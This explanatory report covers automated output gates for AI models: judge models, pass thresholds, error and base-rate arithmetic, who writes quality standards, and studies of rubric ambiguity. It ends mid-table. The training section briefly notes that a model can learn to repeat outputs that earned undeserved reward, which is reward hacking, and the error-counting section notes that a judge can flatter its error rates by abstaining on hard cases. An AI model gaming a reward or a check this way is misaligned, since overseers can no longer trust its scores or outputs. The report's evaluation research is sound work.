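# Quality standards as a gate on AI outputs: who sets them and how a judge model's pass-or-fail decision is validated

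## What an output gate is and how its errors are counted

An output gate is an automated check that passes or fails what an AI model produces. Companies use these gates to check a chatbot's answers before users see them, to test a new version of a system before launch, and to check outputs during training, mostly because they can't employ enough people to read everything a model writes. Software engineers have long used "quality gates" on ordinary code, which is easier to check because a given input should produce one predictable output that a test can look for. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, can answer the same question in many acceptable ways and even more unacceptable ones. Checking its answers therefore takes something like judgement, which a second AI model often supplies. The second model also makes mistakes, and much of what matters about an output gate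 is how often it passes bad outputs and how often it fails good ones.

### Standard, judge and threshold

An output gate has three parts: a standard that describes what counts as acceptable, a judge that applies the standard to an output and returns a verdict, and a threshold for passing. The threshold may be the score one answer needs to pass, or the share of test answers that must pass before a new version ships.

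*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) sets five thresholds for an in-house marketing assistant. Each build must succeed at at least 80% of test tasks, keep track of the conversation in at least 90% of multi-turn research tests, return 95% of answers within 15 seconds, pass at least 95% of safety tests, and show a source for at least 80% of answers that rely on retrieved material. A build that meets all five thresholds moves forward. One that falls below 70% of any target goes back, and anything in between waits for an engineer.

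Several of these numbers came from the system's past performance. Earlier builds had completed roughly 92–95% of tasks, so 80% left a margin, and 15 seconds was about when testers gave up waiting. Such thresholds catch a version that has got worse, but they can't show whether the system was good enough to begin with. Maiorano describes the safety threshold as near-zero tolerance, but oddly it allows one safety test in twenty to fail, to leave room for borderline queries.

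Setting a threshold means choosing how much risk to accept, and it helps to keep that choice visible. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate for systems that answer questions from a company's own documents, with every threshold in a versioned settings file. A client who wants less risk can change a number in the file without changing the code or the evidence. When a gate runs several checks, somebody also has to decide how to combine the results. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, teams either require every check to pass, require a weighted total to reach a threshold, or mix the two.

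### Where a gate can sit

A runtime gate acts on each output before the user receives it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) built one at Anthropic to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A second model reads the answer while Claude is still writing it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the text stops if the estimate crosses a threshold. The user keeps any text that has already appeared, so the second model has to judge the answer early, from only part of it.

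A release gate works on a batch. Engineers run the candidate version on a set of test inputs, the judge scores the outputs, and the totals determine whether the version ships. No user is waiting, so the judge can be slower and more expensive, and a person can review doubtful cases. Much pre-launch testing isn't a gate, because it has a standard and a judge but no threshold that can block a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's safety evaluations could block a ChatGPT update at the time, while it mostly used its tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception to track progress.

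Judge models are also used in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward formula for a version that uses rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Each prompt has its own rubric, and each criterion has a weight, positive if it describes something desirable and negative if it describes something undesirable. The judge answers yes or no on every criterion. The reward is the weight of the desirable criteria the answer meets, plus the weight of the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the total weight.

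Suppose a rubric has two desirable criteria, with weights 5 and 3, and one undesirable criterion with weight −2. An answer that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the third earns (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. "Gate" is a loose word for this, because training makes that answer more likely than one scoring 0.5 rather than passing or failing it. The judge's errors do more lasting damage in training than at runtime, because the model can learn to repeat whatever earned the undeserved reward.

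### Kinds of judge

The simplest judges are fixed rules and executable tests. They check, for example, whether an output contains a forbidden phrase, whether it is in the right format, or whether a program runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that training on mathematics and programming relies on such judges, namely exact matches and unit tests. They are fast and cheap to run, and they return the same verdict every time. They also reject good answers written in an unexpected form. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce published research results, one grader compared answers with 96.124991… and marked 96.12 wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the benchmark, then 95% after Anthropic fixed this and several other faults and made the software around the model less restrictive.

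Trained classifiers are the next step up in complexity. They are models that learn to sort text from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that a traditional classifier is not trained on the written policy itself. People apply the policy when they label the examples, and the classifier has to infer it from the labels. Changing the policy therefore requires new labels and retraining. Sharma and colleagues shorten this process by writing their standard as a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and having a language model generate the training examples from it. The classifier still learns from examples, but the language model can generate a new set when the constitution is revised.

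The third kind is a language model that reads the standard along with the output and reasons to a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and was the first systematic study of it. In that study, GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences between two chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

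Anyone who can write a paragraph can now change such a judge's standard, but running the judge takes additional computation. In its *September 2026* (2026) release notes, UiPath introduces a runtime check of this type for business software and warns customers that every check makes a separate, billable call to a model. OpenAI reports that in some launches safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all the computing power.

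A more complex model isn't necessarily more accurate. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat its policy-reading model. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company runs both. A small, fast classifier picks out the relevant content, and the slower model reviews it.

### One release gate from end to end

Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML*, describe a gate for language models that help investigate fraud and money laundering. The models label suspicious transactions, extract risk factors and draft summaries. The gate comes into play when engineers want to swap in a faster model or a new prompt, and it runs outside the live system. It has six stages:

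1. Investigators review sampled cases and record the correct labels, narratives or scores.
2. Fixed checks test whether the output is in a valid format, has every required field, uses only permitted labels, cites evidence and leaves out prohibited fields.
3. Where a reference answer exists, standard formulas measure how closely the wording and meaning of the output match it.
4. A panel of language models scores the output against a rubric that investigators wrote. Each judge returns scores, a short rationale, and either a confidence level or an abstention.
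5. The new configuration goes forward or the old one stays.
6. After deployment, the team watches the new version in shadow mode or on a small share of the traffic.

The standard here consists of the investigators' rubric, their adjudicated cases and the compliance policy. Stages two to four act as judges, ordered from cheapest to most expensive. When the panel disagrees or its confidence is low, a person decides the case, and that decision is added to the next set of reference cases. The team tests candidate judges for the panel by comparing their verdicts with human labels and checking whether a verdict stays the same when the answers are reordered, an answer is reworded with padding, or a document is badly scanned.

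Naik and colleagues describe in detail how a team would assemble a gate, but they are vaguest about the threshold. A configuration must satisfy the fixed checks and remain "human-aligned", and they put no number on the second requirement. Their measurements concern speed, with throughput on one workload rising from about 630 requests an hour to 3,600. They publish no error rates for the judges, so their account does not show how often the gate is wrong.

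### False passes and false fails

Counting a judge's errors requires a set of outputs for which someone has already decided the correct verdict. This verdict is called the reference label, and it usually comes from human graders. Comparing the judge's verdict with the reference label gives four possible outcomes.

| | Reference label: acceptable | Reference label: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes it** | correct pass | false pass |
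| **Judge fails it** | false fail | correct fail |

In this report, a false pass is an unacceptable output that the judge passes, and a false fail is an acceptable output that it fails. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable outputs that it fails. These definitions follow *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which also uses an extreme case to show why one rate is not enough. A judge that passes everything has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, and its reported pass rate is 100% however bad the outputs are.

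The literature uses different terms, and their meanings vary between papers. Safety researchers are looking for harmful content, so they call a harmful item a "positive" and a harmless item that the system blocked a "false positive", which is a false fail. Sharma and colleagues use the terms this way, as does the follow-up paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). For Lee and colleagues, the positive is a correct answer, so a false positive would be a false pass. The meaning of "sensitivity" also reverses. Anyone comparing error rates across papers has to check which class each paper treats as positive.

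The two-by-two table has no cell for cases where the judge declines to answer or breaks, and it doesn't account for wrong reference labels. A judge can therefore improve its apparent error rates by abstaining on hard cases. Zeloni and colleagues allow four decisions (promote, manual review, block, not evaluable) and send garbled judge replies to a person, because an unflagged score of zero would look the same as a very bad measured result. They test their judge on a public dataset whose labels came from language models, and they decline to call those labels ground truth.

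### The base rate decides what a rejection means

Suppose a runtime gate checks 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are unacceptable, and its judge passes 10% of the bad outputs and fails 2% of the good ones. The gate passes 10 of the 100 bad outputs and rejects the other 90, along with 198 of the 9,900 good ones. Of the 288 outputs it rejects, only 90, or 31%, are bad.

The judge hasn't changed its standards or had a bad day. Good outputs outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the good ones produces more rejections than a high success rate on the bad ones. The share of outputs that are bad to begin with is the base rate, and varying it while the judge stays the same changes the picture completely:

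| Base rate of unacceptable outputs | Rejected, of 10,000 | Share of rejections that are right | Bad outputs let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 209 | 4% | 1 |
| 1% | 288 | 31% | 10 |
| 10% | 1,080 | 83% | 100 |
| 50% | 4,600 | 98% | 500 |

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools for predicting violent re-offending, states the limit in general form, using the percentage of bad cases a tool flags divided by the percentage of good cases it flags. In the example above, that ratio is 90% to 2%, or 45. At a base rate of 1%, the ratio must reach 99 for half of all flags to be right. A judge that catches 90% of bad outputs could therefore fail no more than about one good output in 110.

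Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The judge in the example agrees with the reference labels on 97.9% of outputs, while a judge that passed everything without reading it would agree on 99%. Youden's J and Cohen's kappa, two common summary measures, are both zero for the second judge. The first judge also understates the share of acceptable outputs, passing 97.1% when the true share is 99%. A release gate that used this judge and required a 98% pass rate would therefore hold back a version that meets the threshold.

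Scientific conferences have begun to screen submissions automatically for references invented by language models. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 independent checkers on a benchmark in which more than half of the entries were fabricated or altered. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones, so about 92% of its flags were right. If only 2% of entries were fabricated or altered, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, the same two rates would make about 16% of its flags right, the best result among the independent checkers. For the most aggressive checkers, fewer than one flag in 35 would be right.

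The two underlying rates are also less stable than assumed in the arithmetic. In a smaller test with four models, changing the prompt's wording moved a model's false-fail rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Because every flag amounts to an accusation against a named author, Kim and colleagues recommend that conferences treat a flag only as a reason for human review.

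## Who writes the standard: the documentary record

Whether a pass is false depends on a standard that someone has to write. Companies that build models, companies that deploy them, subject experts, and official bodies write most of these standards. Few of their published documents include a pass mark, and most that include one bind only the company that wrote them.

### Developers' behaviour documents

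OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI reorganised the text around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the changes because models now take more consequential actions and so need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

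That may well suit the model, but it makes the Spec harder to use as the standard for a gate. A judge can check a formatting rule by looking at the answer, but that isn't enough to check for "care", which OpenAI explains as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. To apply that to an answer about a drug dose, a judge needs the medical norms from a source other than the Spec.

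Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in substance. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This matters for gates because a judge model can probably handle easy outputs without an example.

The Spec is clearer about whose instructions take precedence. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The same answer can therefore be right in one product and wrong in another. If a bank limits its chatbot to questions about accounts, the chatbot should decline a request for a soup recipe, but a general assistant would be wrong to decline it.

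OpenAI treats the Spec as a goal for its models rather than a pass mark they must meet before release. Guo and Wolfe (2026) called the Spec "a north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, which presented tests of how well models follow it, and said that OpenAI keeps refining its systems to bring them closer to it.

Anthropic's counterpart is the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which is separate from the "constitution" of permitted and restricted content behind its weapons classifiers. Anthropic also chose judgement over detailed rules, apart from a short list of things Claude must never do. Its usage policy is closer to an ordinary rulebook. It binds customers, who accept it as a condition of service, and mostly concerns forbidden uses. For consumer-facing advice in high-risk areas such as law and medicine, the 2025 version also requires a qualified professional to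 review the output before it goes out. That amounts to a runtime gate with a human judge, who still has to decide what is good enough.

The case for letting developers write the standard is that they know the model best and can train it to comply. Publishing the standard also gives outsiders something to hold them to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a core reason for the Spec is that more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it. The objection is that one company writes the standard, tests its own models against it, and can revise it at any time. Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with the Spec and complain, but the Spec gives them no way to stop a release.

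### Companies that deploy models

The companies that deploy models usually define "acceptable" numerically, because they have to decide whether a product ships. Maiorano's five release thresholds and the settings file that Zeloni and colleagues describe are both standards of this type. Both set a level of quality that a team's build has to meet.

A deployer also knows which mistakes it can tolerate. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, published *Best Practice*, a guide that gives the example of a hiring application. One employer may care most about recall, the share of strong candidates that the system keeps, and another about precision, the share of shortlisted candidates who are strong.

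Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong. One system shortlists 300 people, including 95 of the strong ones, so its recall is 95% and its precision is 32%. A second system shortlists 60 people, including 54 of the strong ones, so its recall is 54% and its precision is 90%. Which system is better depends on whether the employer would rather miss strong applicants or interview weak ones, and a model developer can't determine that without the employer.

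*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), from the US government's measurement agency, NIST, introduces a draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage procedure for assessing whether a system meets the objectives its deployer has chosen. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) NIST argues that requirements differ too much between applications for one fixed test.

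The company setting the pass mark has a conflict of interest, because it also loses money when the product is late. Maiorano, for example, derived several thresholds from what earlier builds had already achieved. Deployers also have little reason to publish their standards, which makes it hard to compare two products that both "passed". The people who bear the errors are often not the customer, as with a rejected job applicant who had no say in whether the employer preferred recall or precision.

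### Physicians and software maintainers

Subject experts can define quality in more detail than either kind of company. For HealthBench (2025), a test of how models handle health conversations, OpenAI recruited 262 physicians. They wrote a separate rubric for each of 5,000 conversations, with more than 48,000 criteria in all. Each criterion can add or subtract up to ten points, so a physician can give more weight to telling someone to call an ambulance than to explaining the symptoms neatly. A judge model then applies the criteria.

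The physicians behind HealthBench decided what earns points and how many. They didn't set a minimum score for a model to be considered fit to advise patients, so HealthBench ranks models but doesn't pass or fail them, and no one is required to follow it. OpenAI chose both the physicians and the conversations, so the physicians were only partly independent of the company.

The coding company Cognition based its standard on a decision that programmers already make. Its FrontierCode 2.0, launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them into the project's code. This gives a pass-or-fail line, at least for each change, and can cover qualities that an automated test misses, such as whether the next programmer will be able to follow the code.

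Merging is still a local standard, since the maintainers of two projects could disagree about the same change and both be right about their own code. A benchmark's verdict that a change would be merged also differs from an actual merge, because only the actual merge leaves someone with code to maintain. Cognition's standard, like HealthBench's, leaves open what share of a model's changes must be mergeable before a company should rely on the model.

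The argument for having experts write the standard is strong where quality depends on knowledge that a developer or deployer lacks. The Network accepts this argument, and its glossary defines a rubric as a grading framework "developed with domain experts". The weakness of relying on experts is that they answer the question they are given. A physician writing criteria for one conversation has no particular reason to ask whether the model treats poorer patients worse across a thousand conversations.

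### Official bodies

Official bodies have mostly written about how to measure. The main American text is AI 800-2, a draft that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released on 30 January 2026. It covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of test items and scores the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a step towards voluntary practices, written mainly for the technical staff of developers, deployers and outside evaluators.

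Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, summarises the draft's advice that evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should also state whether a benchmark measures this directly or through a proxy, report the uncertainty in their scores, and claim no more than the benchmark supports. CAISI also cautions that automated benchmarks suit structured, verifiable and stable tasks better than subjective ones. This is a problem for output gates, since companies use judge models largely because the task is subjective.

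The comment period closed on 31 March, and the document still appears to be a draft. NIST's news list for the centre showed no final version in December 2026, and the Network's July guide still linked to the January text. This is fairly weak evidence, because the list doesn't clearly show the January draft either.

The centre, now called CAISSI, has meanwhile turned to other subjects. In November it opened comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is superintelligence, and uplift is the extra ability a system gives its users. NIST also planned to start testing models on data their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, participation is voluntary, and NIST warned against reading too much into early results from a small number of tasks.

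The guide from the Network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, is for third-party evaluators, who test models for governments and businesses. It is more specific than most official texts about judge models. Under the guide, evaluators should validate a judge's scores against human judgements on a representative sample, check the judge for bias, and keep a log of its verdicts. They should also consider using several judges or several rubrics.

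The Network asks evaluators to keep the test items they use for adjusting prompts separate from those they use for the final result. It suggests roughly two to five items for exploring, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It gives no figure for how many outputs people should label, or how often the judge has to agree with them. An evaluator could follow the advice on validation, find that the judge agrees with people 70% of the time, and have no guidance on whether to use the judge. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the Australian government's summary, says that interpreting results is outside the guide's scope.

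According to the Network, once evaluators decide to automate scoring, they tend to favour qualities that a machine can score easily, and those can displace the quality they set out to measure. The standard can then change without anyone deciding to change it. For example, a team that wants "helpful" answers might end up rewarding answers that contain the right keywords. The Network therefore tells evaluators to treat automation as a separate decision and to check that it doesn't distort what they are measuring.

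The European Union comes closest to setting a binding standard. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. The Network notes that Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, a result must not be an artefact of the test, it must hold outside the test, and others must be able to obtain it again.

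These requirements apply to the evaluation. Signatories set their own level of acceptable risk from the model and must justify it. The chapter also concerns large-scale dangers, such as help with building weapons, so a company could follow all of it and still release a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

ISO/IEC 25059 (2023), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, is a quality model for AI systems. It lists characteristics, including correctness, robustness and transparency, that a buyer and a supplier can turn into requirements, but it doesn't specify how correct or robust a system has to be. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which companies can be certified against, covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a certificate is not evidence that any particular output is good. Both standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them compulsory.

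The case for official bodies is that their standards let buyers compare results from evaluators who use the same methods and report the same details. Private standards rarely allow this. But a method general enough to suit every use can't include the pass mark for any particular one. Official bodies aren't neutral either. When the Network reached a preliminary consensus on evaluation practices, NIST (2026) said that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in its discussions.

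### What two groups asked NIST to change

Two responses to AI 800-2 argue that evaluators can follow good methods and still measure the wrong thing. One is the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which the privacy group EPIC (2026) and 16 other organisations also signed.

The Alliance had tested several language models on recommending houses to potential buyers, looking for racial bias and for steering, which means guiding people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. Automated scoring missed some hallucinations and some faults in the prompt templates, which staff found only by going through the raw data by hand. The Alliance's main conclusion was that choosing what to measure, at the start, is the most consequential decision, because even a perfectly run evaluation won't find discrimination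 if nobody decides to test for it.

The coalition therefore asked NIST to write two tests into the objectives for high-stakes areas such as housing, lending and employment. The first is for disparate treatment, where a model gives different outputs for identical inputs depending on a person's protected group. The second is for disparate impact, where outcomes differ between groups even though the system applies the same rule to everyone. The coalition also wanted results broken down by group, monitoring after deployment, and a plan for replacing the judge model if its provider withdraws it. It asked NIST to recommend what an organisation should do when an evaluation finds a system unfit for its purpose, which would bring the guidance closer to describing a gate.

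Several of these requests ask NIST to "require" something, which it can't really do in a voluntary guideline. Even if NIST accepted all of them, the guideline wouldn't oblige any lender to run the tests. The coalition's better argument is that civil-rights law already governs housing and lending, so in those areas the coalition is asking evaluators to test for an existing standard rather than invent one.

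The second response came from researchers who study AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they asked NIST to make reliability an objective alongside accuracy. Suppose one agent always completes the same 70 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 30, while a second has a 70% chance on every task. Both average 70%. A company can keep the first agent away from the 30 tasks it fails, but it can't rely on the second for any task. If the second agent's attempts are independent, it will complete a given task five times in a row only about 17% of the time.

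The researchers divide reliability into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as a reworded instruction, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail), and safety, which includes how bad the failures are. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

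They call these findings preliminary, and the newest of those models is now about a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed. The argument for repeated runs doesn't depend on that gap, because a single run can't distinguish the two agents in the example.

They also asked for reliability thresholds to inform deployment decisions, with a higher bar for systems that act alone. In their example, an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to replace one. This illustrative figure is the closest either letter comes to proposing a level of quality.

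Neither group seems to have received a public answer. CAISI said at the outset that it didn't plan to publish the feedback, and without a final text, readers can't see which suggestions it took. The coalition may have had the harder task. In slides from 27 March, four days before the letter, NIST (2026) lists an instruction from the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. This suggests the coalition's proposals were unlikely to be welcome, although the instruction predates the letter and concerns a different document.

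The Princeton group had some indirect success. The Network's July guide recommends several trials per test item and refers readers who evaluate agents to the group's research. But the guide presents repeated trials as a way to reduce uncertainty, to be balanced against the budget. The group had objected to a very similar framing in NIST's draft because it wants consistency measured as a quality in itself.

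### Whether "established standards of quality" refers to anything

The phrase "established standards" suggests that someone has worked out what a good output is and that others have accepted the answer. This is true in some fields. Researchers at Princeton University point out that an aircraft system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and that the target depends on how serious a failure would be. For catastrophic failures, the usual limit is about one per billion flight hours. Other people can therefore check an engineer's claim that a flight-control system meets established standards.

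None of the documents above sets requirements for the outputs of language models in general. Part of the difficulty is that the formal definitions depend on requirements set elsewhere. ISO defines quality as the degree to which a thing's characteristics fulfil requirements, and ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required". Aviation regulators supply a list of requirements, but for a chatbot the list might come from OpenAI, a bank or a panel of physicians, or it might not exist.

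There is more agreement about method, although a company can use excellent methods to measure a poor product. NIST and the Network both tell evaluators to define what they are measuring, choose tests that fit it, and report uncertainty. These are not independent endorsements, because the United States belongs to the Network, the guide explicitly builds on AI 800-2, and NIST said that the preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's work.

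The strongest candidates for established standards come from outside AI. Fair-housing law forbids racial steering whether a person or a model does it, and professional rules already govern what doctors and lawyers may tell their clients. These standards bound people long before anyone wanted a judge model to apply them, but they aren't written as rubrics. Someone has to turn "no steering" into criteria that a judge model can check in a list of recommended houses, and whoever does this decides much of the standard.

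A company that says its outputs meet established quality standards tells its customers very little unless it also names the document, its version, the pass mark and whoever checked the outputs. The version matters because a judge working from the Model Spec might have failed an answer on style in September 2026 and passed the same answer in November, with no change to the judge.

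## Studies of whether a written standard settles the verdict

Two careful graders can apply the same rubric to the same answer and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. Suppose an answer scores 5 out of 5 for accuracy and 2 for brevity, and the pass mark is 4.0. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for brevity, the total is 4.1 and the answer passes. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the total is 3.2 and it fails. The verdict changes when the weight on accuracy crosses two-thirds. If the people who wrote the rubric left out the weights, each grader has to decide whether the answer is acceptable.

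Many answers get the same verdict whatever the weights are. One that scores 5 and 4 always passes, and one that scores 3 and 2 always fails. The weights can change the verdict when an answer is good in one respect and poor in another. Verdicts can also vary because graders read a single criterion differently or change their minds about it partway through grading.

### Weights that nobody wrote down

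*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that pick the better of two responses. In its example, a user asks how to get to campus. One response names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in under twelve words. Each meets two of the rubric's four criteria, so the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another. Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge names a winner anyway without stating the trade-off behind its choice.

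TradeoffBench measures how often judges do this, using simple tasks with five yes-or-no criteria. In one version, the judges didn't have to read the responses because the prompt listed which response had done better on each criterion. Under the prompt's rule, a judge should name a winner only if that response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and should answer "underdetermined" if each response is better on something. The prompt explicitly banned majority voting.

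Six freely downloadable models, running without step-by-step reasoning, correctly handled every case that had no conflict. They still named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the responses to see which choices were stable. All 577 stable choices favoured the response that met more criteria, although the prompt had banned this kind of majority vote.

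Judges that reason before answering are much better at following the rule. Three downloadable models with reasoning switched on broke it twice in 9,720 judgments. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, read the actual responses and never broke it in 400 conflicts. But when Pan and colleagues left the trade-offs unspecified, the same model named a winner in 176 of those 400 conflicts, and in 119 of those 176 it didn't state the trade-off it had used. These results suggest that a better model won't fix an incomplete rubric, but the conflicts in TradeoffBench are artificial, so the figures don't show how often a deployed judge would choose a winner without a specified trade-off.

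Pan and colleagues propose a remedy, "identified-first evaluation", that keeps three jobs separate. Software first works out the result under every weighting the rubric permits and issues a verdict only if all the results agree. If somebody needs a verdict on the remaining cases, they write down the extra trade-off and run the calculation again. Finally, they check how often the verdicts match those of the people whose judgement the judge should reproduce.

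The paper concerns comparisons, but the same arithmetic works for a pass mark. If the rubric lets accuracy have a weight from 0.4 to 0.7, answer A's total lies between 3.2 and 4.1, and the gate should send it to a person. If the owner of the standard decides that accuracy must count for at least 0.7, answer A passes, and there is a record of who made that choice.

### The same criteria scored by different people

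Even when the weights are complete, graders can still disagree about the scores. Pan and colleagues measured this without a judge model, using the MultiPref dataset. In MultiPref, four people compare each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also give an overall preference. Pan and colleagues applied the TradeoffBench rule to one person's three scores and checked whether the result matched that person's overall preference. The result was the opposite of the person's preference in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%).

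They then kept the person's overall preference but replaced the three scores with the average of the other three people's scores. The rule now contradicted that preference 780 times, or 28.8%. Using just one other person's scores produced a similar rise, of 29.4 percentage points on 2,175 comparisons, so averaging wasn't the cause.

Better weights couldn't have prevented this, because the rule picks a winner only when there are no trade-offs between criteria. The people had scored the same responses differently on the same criteria. The 0.6% is probably a little low, since someone who already prefers a response may score it higher on every criterion. Even so, a judge model is in the same position as the other three people, because it applies its own interpretation of "helpful" on someone else's behalf.

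A smaller test shows the same problem in judge models. Pan and colleagues used 23 pairs on which the criteria conflicted and all four people agreed about every criterion. GPT-6.1-sol had the explicit rule but still named a winner in 16 of 45 usable attempts. In those attempts, it applied the rule correctly to its own scores, but the scores showed no conflict.

Writing the rubric together doesn't guarantee agreement either. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analyses scores from three readers, all Korean language and literature students who had helped write the 16-criterion rubric they used. They scored 30 essays, six by school students and 24 by language models. Agreement on total scores was 0.61, where 1 means complete agreement, but it was 0.19 for creative content and 0.09 for natural Korean phrasing. One reader rated every model's phrasing above the school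 students', and another rated every model's below. The readers gave 47 of the 1,440 criterion scores as values between the levels the rubric described, and the rubric included no instructions for interpreting them.

The models' essays beat the students' by about 18 points out of 100, and they scored higher with every reader and under every weighting that Park and Han tried. Two of the models were less than two points apart, and their order reversed when content, organisation and expression counted equally. Six student essays are too few to say much about students in general, but the results suggest fairly clearly that, for a gate, the choice of weights matters most for outputs close to the pass mark.

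### Judges that agree with one another

When several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. If so, a model could repair the rubric by clarifying the disputed criteria, with no need to pay people for labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this idea with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The judges scored news summaries, chat dialogues, and medical conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with criteria written by physicians.

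An editing model, which never saw a human label, split each rubric into smaller criteria and rewrote the most disputed ones. As a control, it made the same kind of edits to an equal number of other, randomly chosen criteria. Han and Kim compared six versions, including the original rubric, and fixed their hypotheses before collecting about 130,000 judge responses.

On the news summaries, the judges agreed more with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several graders (0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement), rose from 0.577 to 0.646. The gain over the control was 0.074, so the choice of criteria mattered. But the judges' ranking of the summaries came no closer to the experts' ranking. The correlation between the two changed by −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On the other two datasets, neither agreement among the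 judges nor their agreement with people met the standard for improvement that Han and Kim had set in advance. The control edits matched people slightly better than the targeted edits on all three datasets, although chance could explain the differences.

Han and Kim's explanation is that the editing model can't determine which meaning of an ambiguous criterion the human graders had in mind. If "relevant" could mean "on the topic" or "important", the edited criterion might specify "on the topic", and five judges would then agree about something the experts weren't rating.

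The experiment is limited because three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models, and the edited HealthBench criteria covered only 15% of the medical test items. Failing to detect a change also does not prove there was none. Han and Kim advise using disagreement between judges to find the ambiguous criteria, and a small set of human labels or the original grading instructions to decide what those criteria mean.

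The gap between judges and people also depends on the kind of criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five judges with three people on the same set of questions about culture. On two subjective rubrics, agreement between the judges and the people was 58% and 66% as high as agreement among the people themselves. On a more verifiable rubric, it was 88% as high.

This matters for gates that use a panel of judge models. The fraud-investigation gate that Naik and colleagues describe sends a case to a person when its judges disagree or lack confidence. If the judges all share a misreading and are confident, the gate doesn't send the case to a person who might catch the error.

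### Which criteria judges dispute

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, which presents open-source software for rubric-based grading, looked at which criteria cause disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each applied 931 yes-or-no criteria to the answers of three AI research systems. They disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword, so one criterion can count in several rows:

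| Type of criterion | Verdicts compared | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 30 | 11 | 36.7% |
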